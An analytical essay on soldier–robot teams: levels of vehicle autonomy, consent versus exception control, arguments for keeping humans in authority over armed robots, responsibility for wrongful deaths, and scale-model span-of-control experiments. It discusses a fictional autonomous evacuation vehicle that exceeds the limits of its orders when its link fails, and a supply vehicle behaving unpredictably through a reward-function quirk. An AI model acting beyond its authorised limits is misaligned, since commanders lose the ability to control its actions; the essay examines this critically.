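# Soldier–robot teams and the case for keeping humans in charge of uninhabited military vehicles

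## What a soldier–robot team is and what it means to supervise one

A soldier–robot team is a group of soldiers and uninhabited vehicles that share a military task. An uninhabited vehicle, which many armies call "unmanned", has no crew aboard. It may travel on the ground or in the air, and it may be small enough to fit in a backpack or as large as an aircraft or armoured vehicle weighing many tons. Somebody still has to run it, usually from a distance, and the study of how people do that is called human–robot interaction.

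Armies mostly want these machines for work that is "dull, dirty, or dangerous", a stock phrase used in *Introduction* (Draper and van Breda, 2012), the opening chapter of a NATO task group's report. *An Introduction to Human-Robot Interaction in Military Applications* (Evans, 2010) lists the early jobs. On the ground, soldiers drove robots by remote control for search and rescue and to dispose of bombs and mines. In the air, robots were used for surveillance and, later, strikes. The paper also lists the jobs expected next: more demanding reconnaissance, carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. The British Army's *Human Machine Teaming* page also presents robots as a source of data that soldiers can use to make faster and better decisions.

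### Four ways of running a scout vehicle

A patrol might be moving along a road with an uninhabited scout vehicle a few hundred metres ahead when the vehicle's camera picks up a figure at the roadside holding something long. The figure could be a farmer with a spade or a fighter with a rifle. What happens next depends on how the soldiers are running the vehicle.

Under teleoperation, a soldier in the patrol drives the vehicle. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (ed. Huang, 2008), a vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines teleoperation as a mode in which a person away from the vehicle uses its sensor feedback to work the controls directly or to set small goals continuously. So the soldier sees the figure on a screen, brakes, zooms in and decides what it is. The vehicle provides only a camera and wheels, so nobody is driving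 if the soldier looks away from the screen.

With waypoint control, the soldier has marked points on a map and the vehicle drives itself from one to the next. It may steer round a rock or a ditch unaided. But a simple waypoint vehicle has no instruction for an armed man, so it continues to the next point, perhaps steering round him as it would a tree, unless the soldier happens to be watching the video and stops it or changes the route.

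In supervisory control, the soldier gives the vehicle a goal instead of a path. Here the soldier has told it to scout the road as far as the bridge and report any people. The vehicle works out the route, detects the figure, stops short, sends back a picture and proposes leaving the road to watch from behind a wall. The soldier now has to judge both the figure and the proposal. Draper and van Breda describe this kind of job as overseeing programmed events, making sure the right one starts at the right time, and managing unexpected changes to the plan.

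Under full autonomy, the vehicle gets its mission and completes it without further human help. Its software classifies the figure, and the vehicle halts, detours or drives on. If it carries a weapon and its programming allows it, it could also fire. The patrol may find out afterwards. The NIST definition still limits full autonomy, since the vehicle works "within a defined scope" on a mission that somebody assigned.

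The boundaries between these four categories are not sharp. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* counts typing in waypoints as supervisory control, because the operator sets a target and the autopilot works out how to reach it. The NIST vocabulary classes choosing waypoints on a map as a "method of control", like using a joystick or a hand signal, and the method does not by itself show how intelligent the vehicle is. Waypoint driving is still worth treating as a separate category, because the soldier chooses the path and the vehicle only follows it, and because Army experimenters have compared it with teleoperation as a separate condition.

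One vehicle can also operate in several modes at once. Olson and Wuennenberg describe an aircraft that reports its position automatically while a human handles collision avoidance, because the designers do not trust the intruder alarm. A single number for the whole machine's level of automation does not capture this mix. At a workshop recorded by the National Academies, Cummings, an engineering professor, warned against relying on such numbers.

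### The work of a supervisor

Olson and Wuennenberg, a US Air Force officer and a Canadian Forces officer who were writing about drones in civil airspace, divide supervising into five jobs, which they take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. On the road, the soldier would first plan, deciding what the scout should do and what would count as its going wrong. The soldier would then "teach" the scout by entering the goal and the limits into the control unit, monitor it, and intervene if it goes wrong, finishes early or needs help. Last, the soldier would learn something about how the vehicle behaves and use it on the next road.

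Monitoring and intervening are the hard parts of supervising. According to research that Olson and Wuennenberg review, pilots of highly automated airliners look at the display that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all their displays evenly. If they miss an error in that first check, just after entering an instruction, they may have trouble finding it later. How a supervisor can intervene depends on the controls the vehicle provides. A remote pilot flies the Predator drone with stick and rudder, but the larger Global Hawk offers only limited manual control, so its supervisor has to correct it largely by giving the computer new instructions.

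At a 2004 workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), Charles Shoemaker of the US Army Research Laboratory reported on experimental ground vehicles that had covered 600 kilometres in trials. The vehicles drove themselves for 93 per cent of the distance at Fort Indiantown Gap, a training area, and 96 per cent in an urban setting. They drove themselves for about 88 per cent of the time, and each human intervention lasted one to three minutes. This was impressive driving for its day, but it meant that the soldier supervising a vehicle had long stretches with nothing to do and then had to work out quickly why it was stuck. The trials did not test judgment about people on the road.

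The Army wanted robots to do much more than drive. *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, a set of Army Research Laboratory slides (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 2014), describes a shift from robots as tools to robots as teammates, with soldiers changing from operators into teammates or supervisors. The slides quote a general who asked for "a robot that acts like my bird dog". In their worked example, a soldier gives a robot a spoken order to watch the back of a building and report suspicious activity. The robot must work out which building the soldier means, confirm it (for example, by pointing a laser at it), choose a place to watch from, get there without exposing itself, look for people at the exits, send updates and rejoin the unit. The slides present this as a plan for an experiment that autumn, so they are evidence of the laboratory's goals, not of its robots' abilities.

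### Consent, exception and "the loop"

Once a vehicle can propose its own actions, someone has to decide what happens between the proposal and the act. Two arrangements matter most in what follows. Olson and Wuennenberg take the names for both from Charles Billings's aviation scale, which runs from direct manual control to fully autonomous operation.

- **Management by consent**: the machine proposes an action and waits until a human approves it.
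- **Management by exception**: the machine acts on its own choice unless a human overrides it.

In the road example, a scout under management by consent stops, proposes to move behind the wall and waits until the soldier agrees. Under management by exception, it starts moving and informs the soldier, who can call it back. In both cases the soldier holds final decision authority, meaning the right to approve, change or stop what the machine does. If the soldier doesn't answer because they are busy, under fire or slow, the machine does nothing under consent but goes ahead under exception. This difference hardly matters for a detour behind a wall, but it matters a great deal for the use of a weapon.

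Both arrangements are hard on the operator. In Olson and Wuennenberg's example of collision avoidance, an aircraft under consent needs the operator's approval before it swerves. The operator needs enough information and time to give what they call informed consent, and they cite research suggesting that this may be difficult when time is short. Under exception the aircraft doesn't wait for approval, but Olson and Wuennenberg think this may demand even more of the operator, who has to recognise what the system is doing and why, decide that it is wrong, and have some means of stopping it.

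Billings's scale places management by delegation between consent and ordinary remote control. At this step, the human gives specific instructions and the automation follows them for as long as it can. The waypoint vehicle is close to this. It makes no proposals for the human to approve.

Public debate uses different words for much the same distinction. Consent roughly corresponds to having a human "in the loop", which means the machine cannot finish an action until the person has done something. Exception roughly corresponds to having a human "on the loop", who watches the process and can interrupt it.

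People use phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In the National Research Council summary, operators "in the control loop" include monitors and supervisors as well as drivers. On the scale of automation levels published by the website EU Drone Port, a human who continuously supervises is "on the loop" and must have enough information to step back "in". At the next level up, "manage by exception", the machine raises an alert when there is a problem and nobody has to watch. Billings's version of management by exception is much stricter, because the human has to catch the error. Since usage varies, it helps to ask what a weapon described as having a human in the loop does if the human does nothing.

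### Autonomy under orders

*Humans and Autonomy*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), cites a dictionary definition of autonomy as not being subject to outside control, and warns that the term may mislead in a military setting. The report uses the term more narrowly. It defines an intelligent agent as software with clear objectives that can monitor its surroundings and generate courses of action to reach those objectives. The agent is autonomous in that it makes the plans, but it remains subordinate to a human supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander.

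Researchers place all combat systems under ultimate human control because battlefields are uncertain and lives are at stake. They rely more, however, on a comparison with a soldier. A commander states an intent without directing a soldier's every movement, and the Army encourages soldiers to show initiative within that intent. Similarly, an agent may swerve to avoid a collision without asking first, and a human may take control back to stop it from firing on its own side. This is why researchers can call a vehicle both autonomous and supervised without, in their own terms, contradicting themselves.

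Huang defines autonomy similarly in the NIST vocabulary, as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act towards goals assigned by a human operator or by another system in communication with it. Usage still varies, even among researchers connected to the Army Research Laboratory. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with two co-authors from that laboratory, defines autonomy by self-determination and operation without human intervention, and reserves "automation" for machines that depend on outside control. The scout that stops and proposes a detour hardly counts as autonomous under this definition, although it is a clear example of autonomy under the 2017 one.

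A human who is defined as a robot's supervisor may still be unable to supervise it. Barnes and colleagues call this the "conundrum of control". They write that human agreement to each of the agent's decisions may not be practical when conditions change fast, and that effective supervision of many vehicles may be difficult or even impossible. They describe a missile-defence arrangement in which an operator can override the system up to a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically. This is management by exception until the limit, but the operator has no control over the system in the few seconds that matter most.

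### Where the research came from

Much of this thinking developed around Future Combat Systems, a US Army procurement programme of the 2000s that planned a family of crewed and uninhabited vehicles joined by a single network. The plans that Shoemaker presented in 2004 included robots of up to 40 pounds that a soldier could carry, two-ton "mules" that would follow a squad with its supplies, and Armed Robotic Vehicles of 10 to 15 tons. He put American spending on robotics-related work at about $750 million a year, up from some $40 million two decades earlier. The programme also influenced the vocabulary. *Terminology for Specifying the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (Huang, 2004), the first edition of the NIST terms, included extensions written for Future Combat Systems.

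To find out whether soldiers could run all these machines, the Army Research Laboratory and the Army's tank research centre set up a five-year programme on human–robot interaction. The research psychologist Michael Barnes led it, with the University of Central Florida as a main academic partner. Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues (2008) reported in *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* that the programme's researchers had published nearly 100 papers by December 2008. Barnes and Jentsch (2010) then gathered the results in *Human-Robot Interactions in Future Military Operations*, a book of 23 chapters, with contributions from outside the programme to widen its scope. In the overview chapter, "Soldier-Robot Teams in Future Battlefields", Barnes and Evans counted over 100 papers. NATO ran parallel efforts, and the task group that Draper and van Breda introduced arranged 15 technology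 demonstrations in eight countries, many of them with real vehicles on land, on water or in the air.

The American experiments relied far more on simulation. The Florida team ran seven simulation studies of reconnaissance in an imitation Iraqi city, with robots that copied the size, weight and functions of the planned Armed Robotic Vehicle. Jessie Chen's group at the Army Research Laboratory used simulated crew stations like those a soldier might have inside an armoured vehicle. There were exceptions, such as tests of sound and vibration signals in a real Humvee driving over gravel and rough ground, though the robot task in those tests was also simulated. Simulation was a sensible choice when the vehicle did not yet exist, and it let experimenters decide exactly how often the automation would be wrong. It suits questions about attention and trust, but it provides much weaker evidence about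 the effects of dust, broken ground, failing radios or an enemy trying to fool the sensors.

The vehicle never entered service. The Department of Defense cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, the year before the book came out. Research on soldiers and robots continued. Also in 2009, the Army began the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance with universities and industry. According to the military news service DVIDS, the alliance ran for a decade and pushed government and industry to treat robots as teammates.

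## The argument for human authority in the Army and NATO overviews

The researchers in these programmes agreed that a human should keep final decision authority over an armed robot, but they never laid out the whole case in one place. Parts of it are in Barnes and Jentsch's 2010 book and the Army Research Laboratory's 2017 report on autonomy. Other parts come from an earlier NATO task group of seven countries, whose work Draper, Reising and Taylor introduced and summarized in *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (2006). Put together, the argument has seven premises.

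1. Armies will fight with crewed and uninhabited systems side by side. The overview chapter in the 2010 book predicts that intelligent machines will supplement traditional crewed forces, and that each service and each ally will have its own set.
2. The larger a robot's role, the more exacting the planning, and the more commanders and their staffs will scrutinise the robot and redirect it during the mission. This prediction also comes from the overview chapter.
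3. Automation is brittle. Draper and colleagues trace this to decision software whose rules the designers fix early on, so that it cannot resolve situations they did not foresee.
4. Machines do not grasp the consequences of lethal force. Draper and colleagues write that computers cannot "appreciate implications" or "judge consequences".
5. Enemy fighters hide among civilians, avoid recognisable military vehicles and practise deception, so an autonomous machine will find it very hard to tell a fighter from a bystander.
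6. The link between vehicle and operator can fail, whether because of sunspots or because an enemy jams it.
7. The public will forgive machines less than people. Barnes and colleagues expect it to be "far less forgiving", at least at first, when a computer error kills someone than when a human makes the same mistake.

Draper and colleagues conclude that any autonomous system will continue to depend on targeting decisions in which "a human makes the ultimate decision to engage a target".

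The seven premises, which concern machines, enemies, radios and public opinion, do not by themselves show that humans should stay in charge. One could as easily conclude from them that nobody should build armed robots at all. The argument also needs the premise that a person supervising from a distance would decide better than the machine. Draper and colleagues believe this, writing that experienced human judgement can weigh the wider context and see through new deceptions. But they assert it more than they argue for it, and in a sense they start from it, since their introduction opens by stating that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion".

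They also stray from it in a passage on swarms, where they imagine uninhabited aircraft with orders to loiter over enemy territory and destroy any surface-to-air missiles they find. They write that the aircraft would be acting within the level of responsibility that the human operator had given them. This differs greatly from having a human decide on each target, and much of the later dispute over human authority has been about that difference.

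### The risks they listed

Barnes and colleagues warn that more effective weapons may bring two widely feared outcomes, fratricide (killing soldiers on one's own side) and civilian deaths. Most of the risks that Draper and colleagues list concern the operator. A low-bandwidth data link or a gap in the sensors' coverage leaves the operator with a "keyhole perspective", which can impair decisions. Signal delays may make it impossible to steer the vehicle directly. Operators who seldom do a job by hand lose the skill for it, and those who rely almost entirely on the automation face overload as soon as something abnormal happens. Handing a vehicle from one operator to another is among the riskiest phases of an operation, because the new operator has to understand the situation at least as well as the previous one. They set one possible benefit against these risks, which is that a crew on the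 ground may have more bandwidth and more sources of information than a crew on board, and so could have better situation awareness.

Airliners had already shown what overload looks like in practice. *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, an early paper on Future Combat Systems by Barnett and Holmquist, recounts the case of a Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not notice how serious the problem had become. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. The paper also describes a simulator experiment in which pilots reacted to an automated report of an engine fire without checking the other instruments, which did not confirm it. In another study, pilots switched back to manual control with little difficulty on routine flights but made many errors when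 conditions were abnormal. People also check automation less often the more reliable it is, so they become less likely to notice the rare failure.

This evidence comes from professional crews who were not under fire, so it probably understates the trouble a soldier would have. It also exposes a weakness in the overviews' reasoning. They call for a human ready to take over because automation is brittle, but a human who has just had to take over from failed automation is likely to perform badly. Barnett and Holmquist add that a soldier watching several robots needs sustained attention and divided attention at once, which they call "an impossible task".

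Draper and colleagues think a better interface is part of the remedy. It should show what the automation is doing and plans to do, and let operators assess a situation independently of the machine's recommendation. An example in *The Legal and Moral Challenges Facing the 21st Century Air Commander*, by the RAF officer Myers, suggests how hard such an assessment can be. Myers invents a strike in which an uninhabited British aircraft destroys a vehicle in Uzbekistan that is thought to be carrying a rebel leader. Before the strike, software judges a radio voice 80 per cent likely to be the leader's. Radar then finds two armoured carriers nearby, and another aircraft detects a phone that the leader is 80 per cent likely to be using. Myers puts the chance that the leader is in the front vehicle at only 32 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) and remarks that people would intuitively put it much higher.

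Intuition is partly right here. Multiplying is correct if the identification fails when either clue is wrong. But if the voice and the phone are independent evidence for the same thing, they strengthen each other. Starting from even odds, two clues at 4 to 1 combine to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent, and halving that for the two vehicles gives 47 per cent. A commander who sees only a percentage on a screen cannot know which calculation produced it. Approving the strike on that basis would technically satisfy "a human makes the ultimate decision" but add very little judgement.

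### Premises that engineers may overturn

Group Captain Clive Blount complained in the RAF's *Air Power Review* that people discussing remote weapons spent less time on "Should we?" than on "Can we?". The premises of the argument for human authority should be sorted in a similar way, because some of them describe what machines could not do at a particular date.

The prediction of mixed forces came true early. According to Brookings' *Tactical Generals*, no American ground robots took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but nearly 12,000 were in the country by 2008. Soldiers drove most of them by remote control, so their numbers are not evidence of autonomy.

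The prediction about planning and scrutiny probably holds for the vehicles it was meant to cover, which were few, heavy and expensive, but it fits small drones badly. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* reports 19,704 recorded drone attacks in 2024 and notes that many current machines cost as little as $2,000, against about $7 million for an American military drone at the start of the century. A staff has good reason to watch and redirect a ten-ton armed robot, but much less reason to do so for a cheap drone that may not come back.

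Draper and colleagues attribute brittleness to rules fixed in code at the design stage, an explanation that does not apply to systems that learn from data. They did not think the problem was permanent, and proposed to address it with more automation, an "artificial cognitive unit" that would share the supervisor's job. They expected a lasting trade-off in which more automation makes a system less predictable, and this has held up better. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI-enabled machine may behave in ways nobody can predict in every circumstance. In their hypothetical example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, and the soldiers decide that it has grown fond of him.

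The claim that machines cannot grasp consequences combines two ideas. The first is that a computer cannot apply knowledge or work out the implications of an act. That was reasonable to say in 2006, but it is no longer tenable as a flat claim, because AI models now do both in ordinary language. The second is that killing a person does not matter to the machine. This may well remain true, but it is equally true of a guided bomb, and nobody objects to that because the bomb does not choose its target. The second idea is therefore an objection only if the machine makes the choice, and whether it should do so is the question in dispute.

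Fighters who hide among civilians are hard for people to identify too. In April 1999 the pilot of a NATO F-16 over Kosovo mistook a convoy of refugees for a Serbian military column, and the attacks killed about 70 civilians. Myers blames the minimum height that NATO commanders had imposed to protect their aircrews, and thinks a lower-flying pilot would probably have seen the mistake. The difficulty of the task does not show whether people or machines are better at it, and the answer could change with every generation of sensors.

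Failing links are an odd item in the list because they count against human authority at least as much as for it. Draper and colleagues acknowledge that when the link fails, the operator can neither recognise an unexpected situation nor react to it. They want aircraft to have enough autonomy on board to complete their missions under jamming while staying within their rules of engagement. In their example, one such rule allows an aircraft to use force only if the human operator authorises it, so without a link it can fly home but cannot attack.

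Barnes and colleagues cite nothing for their claim about public forgiveness, and they qualify it with "at least initially", which allows that it may stop being true. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study, reported by Hepworth and colleagues, in which Paul Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found US military cadets more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans. The cadets' preference is only indirect evidence of how the public would judge a fatal accident. Even if the claim is true, it is a prediction about blame, and a government could respond by keeping a human in the chain mainly to have someone to blame.

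### What better sensors would not settle

Other claims in the overviews do not depend on the state of the technology. Draper and colleagues hold that a commander may delegate some responsibility to a machine, but that "the authority and accountability for the delegation ultimately remains with humans". This claim concerns who must answer for a use of force.

The law of war requires more than accurate identification. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) gives an example from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside.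 The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters at much greater risk to themselves, or withdraw and give up the ground. Even if a perfect sensor counted the people inside, someone would still have to decide how many civilian deaths would be too many and how much extra danger the soldiers should accept to prevent them.

This doesn't show that a machine could never give a defensible answer. It does mean that somebody has to own the answer.

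### Burridge's forecast

In the NATO chapters, Draper and colleagues quote a prediction about the legitimacy of "robotic warfare" that events have since tested. Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, a senior RAF commander, accepted that technology would make such warfare possible but did not believe that armed forces would be allowed to practise it. He thought future international law would not accept uninhabited combat aircraft "controlled from 10 time zones away to prosecute a battle". He expected a person in the loop, positive identification and a feel for what was happening on the ground to become more important. He also argued that winning over a local population requires an "emotional connectivity" with the battlefield, which robotic warfare erodes.

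He was wrong about distance almost immediately. Myers noted that British crews in the United States were already flying an armed American drone over Iraq by satellite. In late 2007, the RAF began operating its own Reaper drones from a base in Nevada, according to FlightGlobal. Nevada is about twelve hours behind Afghanistan, so ten time zones was an underestimate. In spring 2013, a crew at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire carried out the first strike in Afghanistan controlled from British soil. BBC News' *Armed drones operated from RAF base in UK, says MoD* reported that campaigners held a protest rally there, but the flights continued. The RAF later marked ten years of continuous operations from Waddington over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

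Other countries followed. The Australian Army Research Centre counts three states with armed drones in 2010 and more than 40 by 2024. It also gives a current figure of 118, which presumably includes much smaller machines. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, which covers only larger reusable aircraft, lists 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Germany held back for years while its public argued about the ethics and legality of such weapons, then agreed to buy them in 2022. Since May 2026, crews at an air base in Belgium have flown surveillance drones stationed in Sicily.

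No general rule against remote combat emerged, and Myers found nothing inherently illegal in uninhabited combat aircraft. According to Swissinfo, the main controversy used to be American killings in countries such as Pakistan, with which the United States was not at war. The legal objection was to where the strikes took place and on what authority, and the pilot's distance from them was secondary. Bagwell, a senior RAF officer, later said in Drone Wars UK's *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell* that he struggled to see why people singled out drones.

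But Burridge had combined two predictions, one about distance and one about keeping a person in the loop. A Reaper is remote, but a human crew controls it and decides when to fire. Van Diggelen and colleagues make the same point about the armed drones that the United States used after the attacks of September 2001, which acted only on a remote operator's command. The spread of such aircraft therefore refutes his prediction about distance but does not test the other. He may have been more accurate about the person in the loop, since the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons still works with a phrase that requires human involvement, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

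His remark about local populations is harder to check. Dozens of governments have accepted remote strikes, but that is weak evidence of whether local people accept them. Drone Wars UK lists civilian deaths from drone strikes in countries including Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Human authority has had opponents both inside and outside the armed forces. Wing Commander Guy Edwards, also in *Air Power Review*, contended that none of the arguments against highly automated weapons are "truly compelling", and warned that countries that avoided the subject could suffer a severe military disadvantage. Beldon (2015) won an RAF prize for an essay in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asking in the subtitle whether such weapons might be war's "Best Humanitarian Hope".

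The best-known version of the humanitarian argument belongs to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin expects that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin contrasts this with the record of human troops, including a US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that violated them.

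This is a serious argument because it compares the machine with real soldiers, not ideal ones. Its most persuasive part concerns soldiers' fear for their own lives, but that fear disappears as soon as the crew leaves the vehicle, even if a human still makes the decisions. An uninhabited aircraft could have flown low over that convoy in Kosovo with a human still choosing whether to attack. To justify removing the human decision as well, Arkin must also argue that software will apply the law better than a remote operator who is in no danger. A governor that blocks forbidden attacks could also act as a check on human orders, which would provide much of the benefit while preserving human authority.

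Ramos (2026) draws on his own experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still thinks letting a machine make that decision would be a mistake. A child crouching at a roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which by reading intent and context. Software matches patterns in pixels. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and argues that more data will not change that.

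The story fits the thesis poorly, because Ramos had good information, experienced people and the authority to decide, and still got it wrong. He concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Describing how software works also does not show that it makes worse decisions, since one could describe a frightened platoon leader in equally deflating terms. His account does support a division of labour in which the machine warns and the human decides. He limits his claim to close combat on the ground and allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude.

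That concession matters for the argument from speed. Hepworth and colleagues write that AI promises faster decisions, and that direct human control "negates its advantages" when the aim is to "out-decide an adversary". Van Diggelen and colleagues give defence against hypersonic missiles as a case where events move too fast for a human to steer. It is a strong case, but there are few bystanders in the sky to confuse with the target. The argument is much weaker in a street, where a few more seconds of looking may save a child. If the target has been wrongly identified, a faster decision only brings the consequences sooner.

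The argument from jammed links is harder to limit to particular cases, because jamming can happen wherever radios are used. Hepworth and colleagues observe that vehicles which depend on continuous, high-bandwidth connections are "vulnerable to interference and degradation", and conclude that human control may be impossible where a constant connection cannot be maintained. Rules can forbid a machine to start anything new once it loses contact. US Directive 3000.09 does this for semi-autonomous weapons, which may not then select new targets. But this means an enemy who can jam the link can also disarm the weapon, perhaps when the soldiers behind it need it most. Defenders of human authority have to accept that loss or find a way for a human to decide before the link fails.

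### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons would stand even if engineers were right about everything the weapons can do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he considers an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and asks who could be held responsible. It would be hard to blame the programmers if they had warned of the system's limits, or if the weapon had learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander ordered the attack but did not control the choice of target, so it seems unfair to punish the commander for the machine's decision. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can.

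Myers's invented strike in Uzbekistan is a similar case. Early analysis suggests that up to 15 civilians may have died, the International Criminal Court takes an interest, and the Ministry of Defence has to arrest somebody. Myers asks who should be charged. The operations controller in England did not order the mission. The engineers who loaded the bombs did not know where the aircraft would patrol, and the software engineer did not even know it was in use.

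Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that autonomous weapons do not deploy themselves and that human decisions always lead up to their use, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because Sparrow can grant that many people contributed to a particular killing and still deny that any of them deserves the blame for it. Myers's example shows how people can all contribute without any of them knowing enough to be guilty. The reply works better against a less demanding version of the worry. If an army names one commander in advance who will answer for whatever the weapon does within given limits, and that commander knows the limits and accepts them, it isn't obviously unjust to hold them to it.

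Sparrow argues against weapons that choose for themselves, but his argument does not show that adding a human fixes the problem. Van Diggelen and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A human who receives control too late, or with too little information, takes the blame for design faults without ever having been in charge. Ramos was in the opposite position. Right after the shooting, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could say that honestly because he had known his people, heard their reports and been free to refuse. His story supports this argument about responsibility much better than it supports the claim that humans judge more accurately.

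### From human control to human command

Human authority that goes beyond formal approval is usually called "meaningful human control". The phrase became prominent in the campaign against autonomous weapons, and in 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. Under van Diggelen and colleagues' strict definition, humans make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values, and have the time and information to make them properly. Hepworth and colleagues find four requirements that recur in other definitions: operators have training and clear information; they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it; the system is predictable and well tested; and someone is accountable for it from design to retirement.

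The strict definition still allows a human to decide in advance, which Van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. Prior control gives people time to think, which real-time control may not, but it relies on older information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend using both. In their view, a guided torpedo makes no moral decision, because the crew made it at launch. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, or an uninhabited boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They admit that there is no clear boundary between a machine carrying out a human's decision and making its own.

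Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the word "control" with "meaningful human command", a term they take from a 2023 paper by Devitt and adapt to mission command, the military name for leading soldiers by intent. A machine would act on its own within the commander's intent, and accountability would rest on the whole unit's training, rules and norms rather than on one operator's ability to intervene. The idea has roots in the NATO study, where Draper and colleagues recommended delegation as a method that had worked throughout the history of warfare. They also recommended "contracts" in which an operator sets limits on what the software may do.

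To show how this would work, Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional example. A soldier is badly wounded and air evacuation is too dangerous, so the commander sends the casualty to surgery in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one with moderate risk of detection. The orders put concealment ahead of speed and require the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message fails to get through, so it takes the detour because it infers that the commander would want it to. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is partway along the detour.

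The story makes command look attractive because the passenger might have died if the vehicle had waited by the tree for a signal. But the example is a forgiving one, since a 7 per cent detour puts nobody outside the vehicle at risk. A weapon that exceeded its limits in the same way might kill people whom no human had decided to attack. The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than it looks. Mission command among soldiers rests on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not apply to machines. They replace it with the commander's confidence in the vehicle, built up through testing and training.

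The vehicle should not have made this choice under the strict definition of meaningful human control, because the choice meant weighing a soldier's life against the danger of detection. Under meaningful human command, the same choice showed disciplined initiative. The commander approved the detour after the vehicle had set off, and if the casualty had died during it, the commander would have had to answer for a decision the vehicle made outside the limits of its orders.

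## How many robots one soldier can control: the scale-model city experiments

The case for human authority depends on the supervisor having time to supervise. That is less likely when one soldier has several vehicles, but armies have an obvious reason to do this, since a robot with its own full-time operator frees nobody for other work. Researchers use "span of control" to mean the number of robots one person can supervise without losing performance. Estimates range from less than one robot per person to more than a hundred, partly because the people making them have different jobs in mind for the human.

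### A model city with hidden drivers

The University of Central Florida's model Iraqi city had a scale of 1:35, so a six-metre vehicle would be about 17 centimetres long. Participants sent stand-ins for the planned Armed Robotic Vehicle through its streets to look for targets. The vehicles appeared to be semi-autonomous, but hidden human drivers steered them. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, after the man behind the curtain.

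One drawback of having a driver pretend to be an unreliable robot is that the driver makes the mistakes a person would think of, while real software can get stuck for reasons nobody in the room understands.

The experimenters varied the number of operators (one or two), the number of vehicles (one or two), the reliability of the vehicles (high or low) and the difficulty of the tasks (easy or hard). Participants completed four 20-minute sessions.

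Two-person teams identified 70 per cent more targets on average than people working alone, and 190 per cent more in the worst conditions. In *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues round the larger figure to "nearly 200%" and read it as a sign of synergy between team members. That is fair for the worst conditions, where a pair found 2.9 times as many targets as one person, or 45 per cent more per head. On average, though, a pair found only 1.7 times as many, which is 15 per cent fewer per head than a person working alone.

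The result was starker for vehicles: giving a lone operator a second vehicle cut performance by up to half. In the worst cases, the operator would have done better with only one.

The participants were novices, and they found only about 20 per cent of the targets. Trained soldiers might well have done better and might have coped with the second vehicle. Because the overall score was so low, an improvement of 70 per cent could mean finding 25 targets in a hundred instead of 15, which is a real gain but would leave a patrol exposed to the other 75. A supervisor who misses that many has few targets to make decisions about, unless the machine finds them and the human merely approves them.

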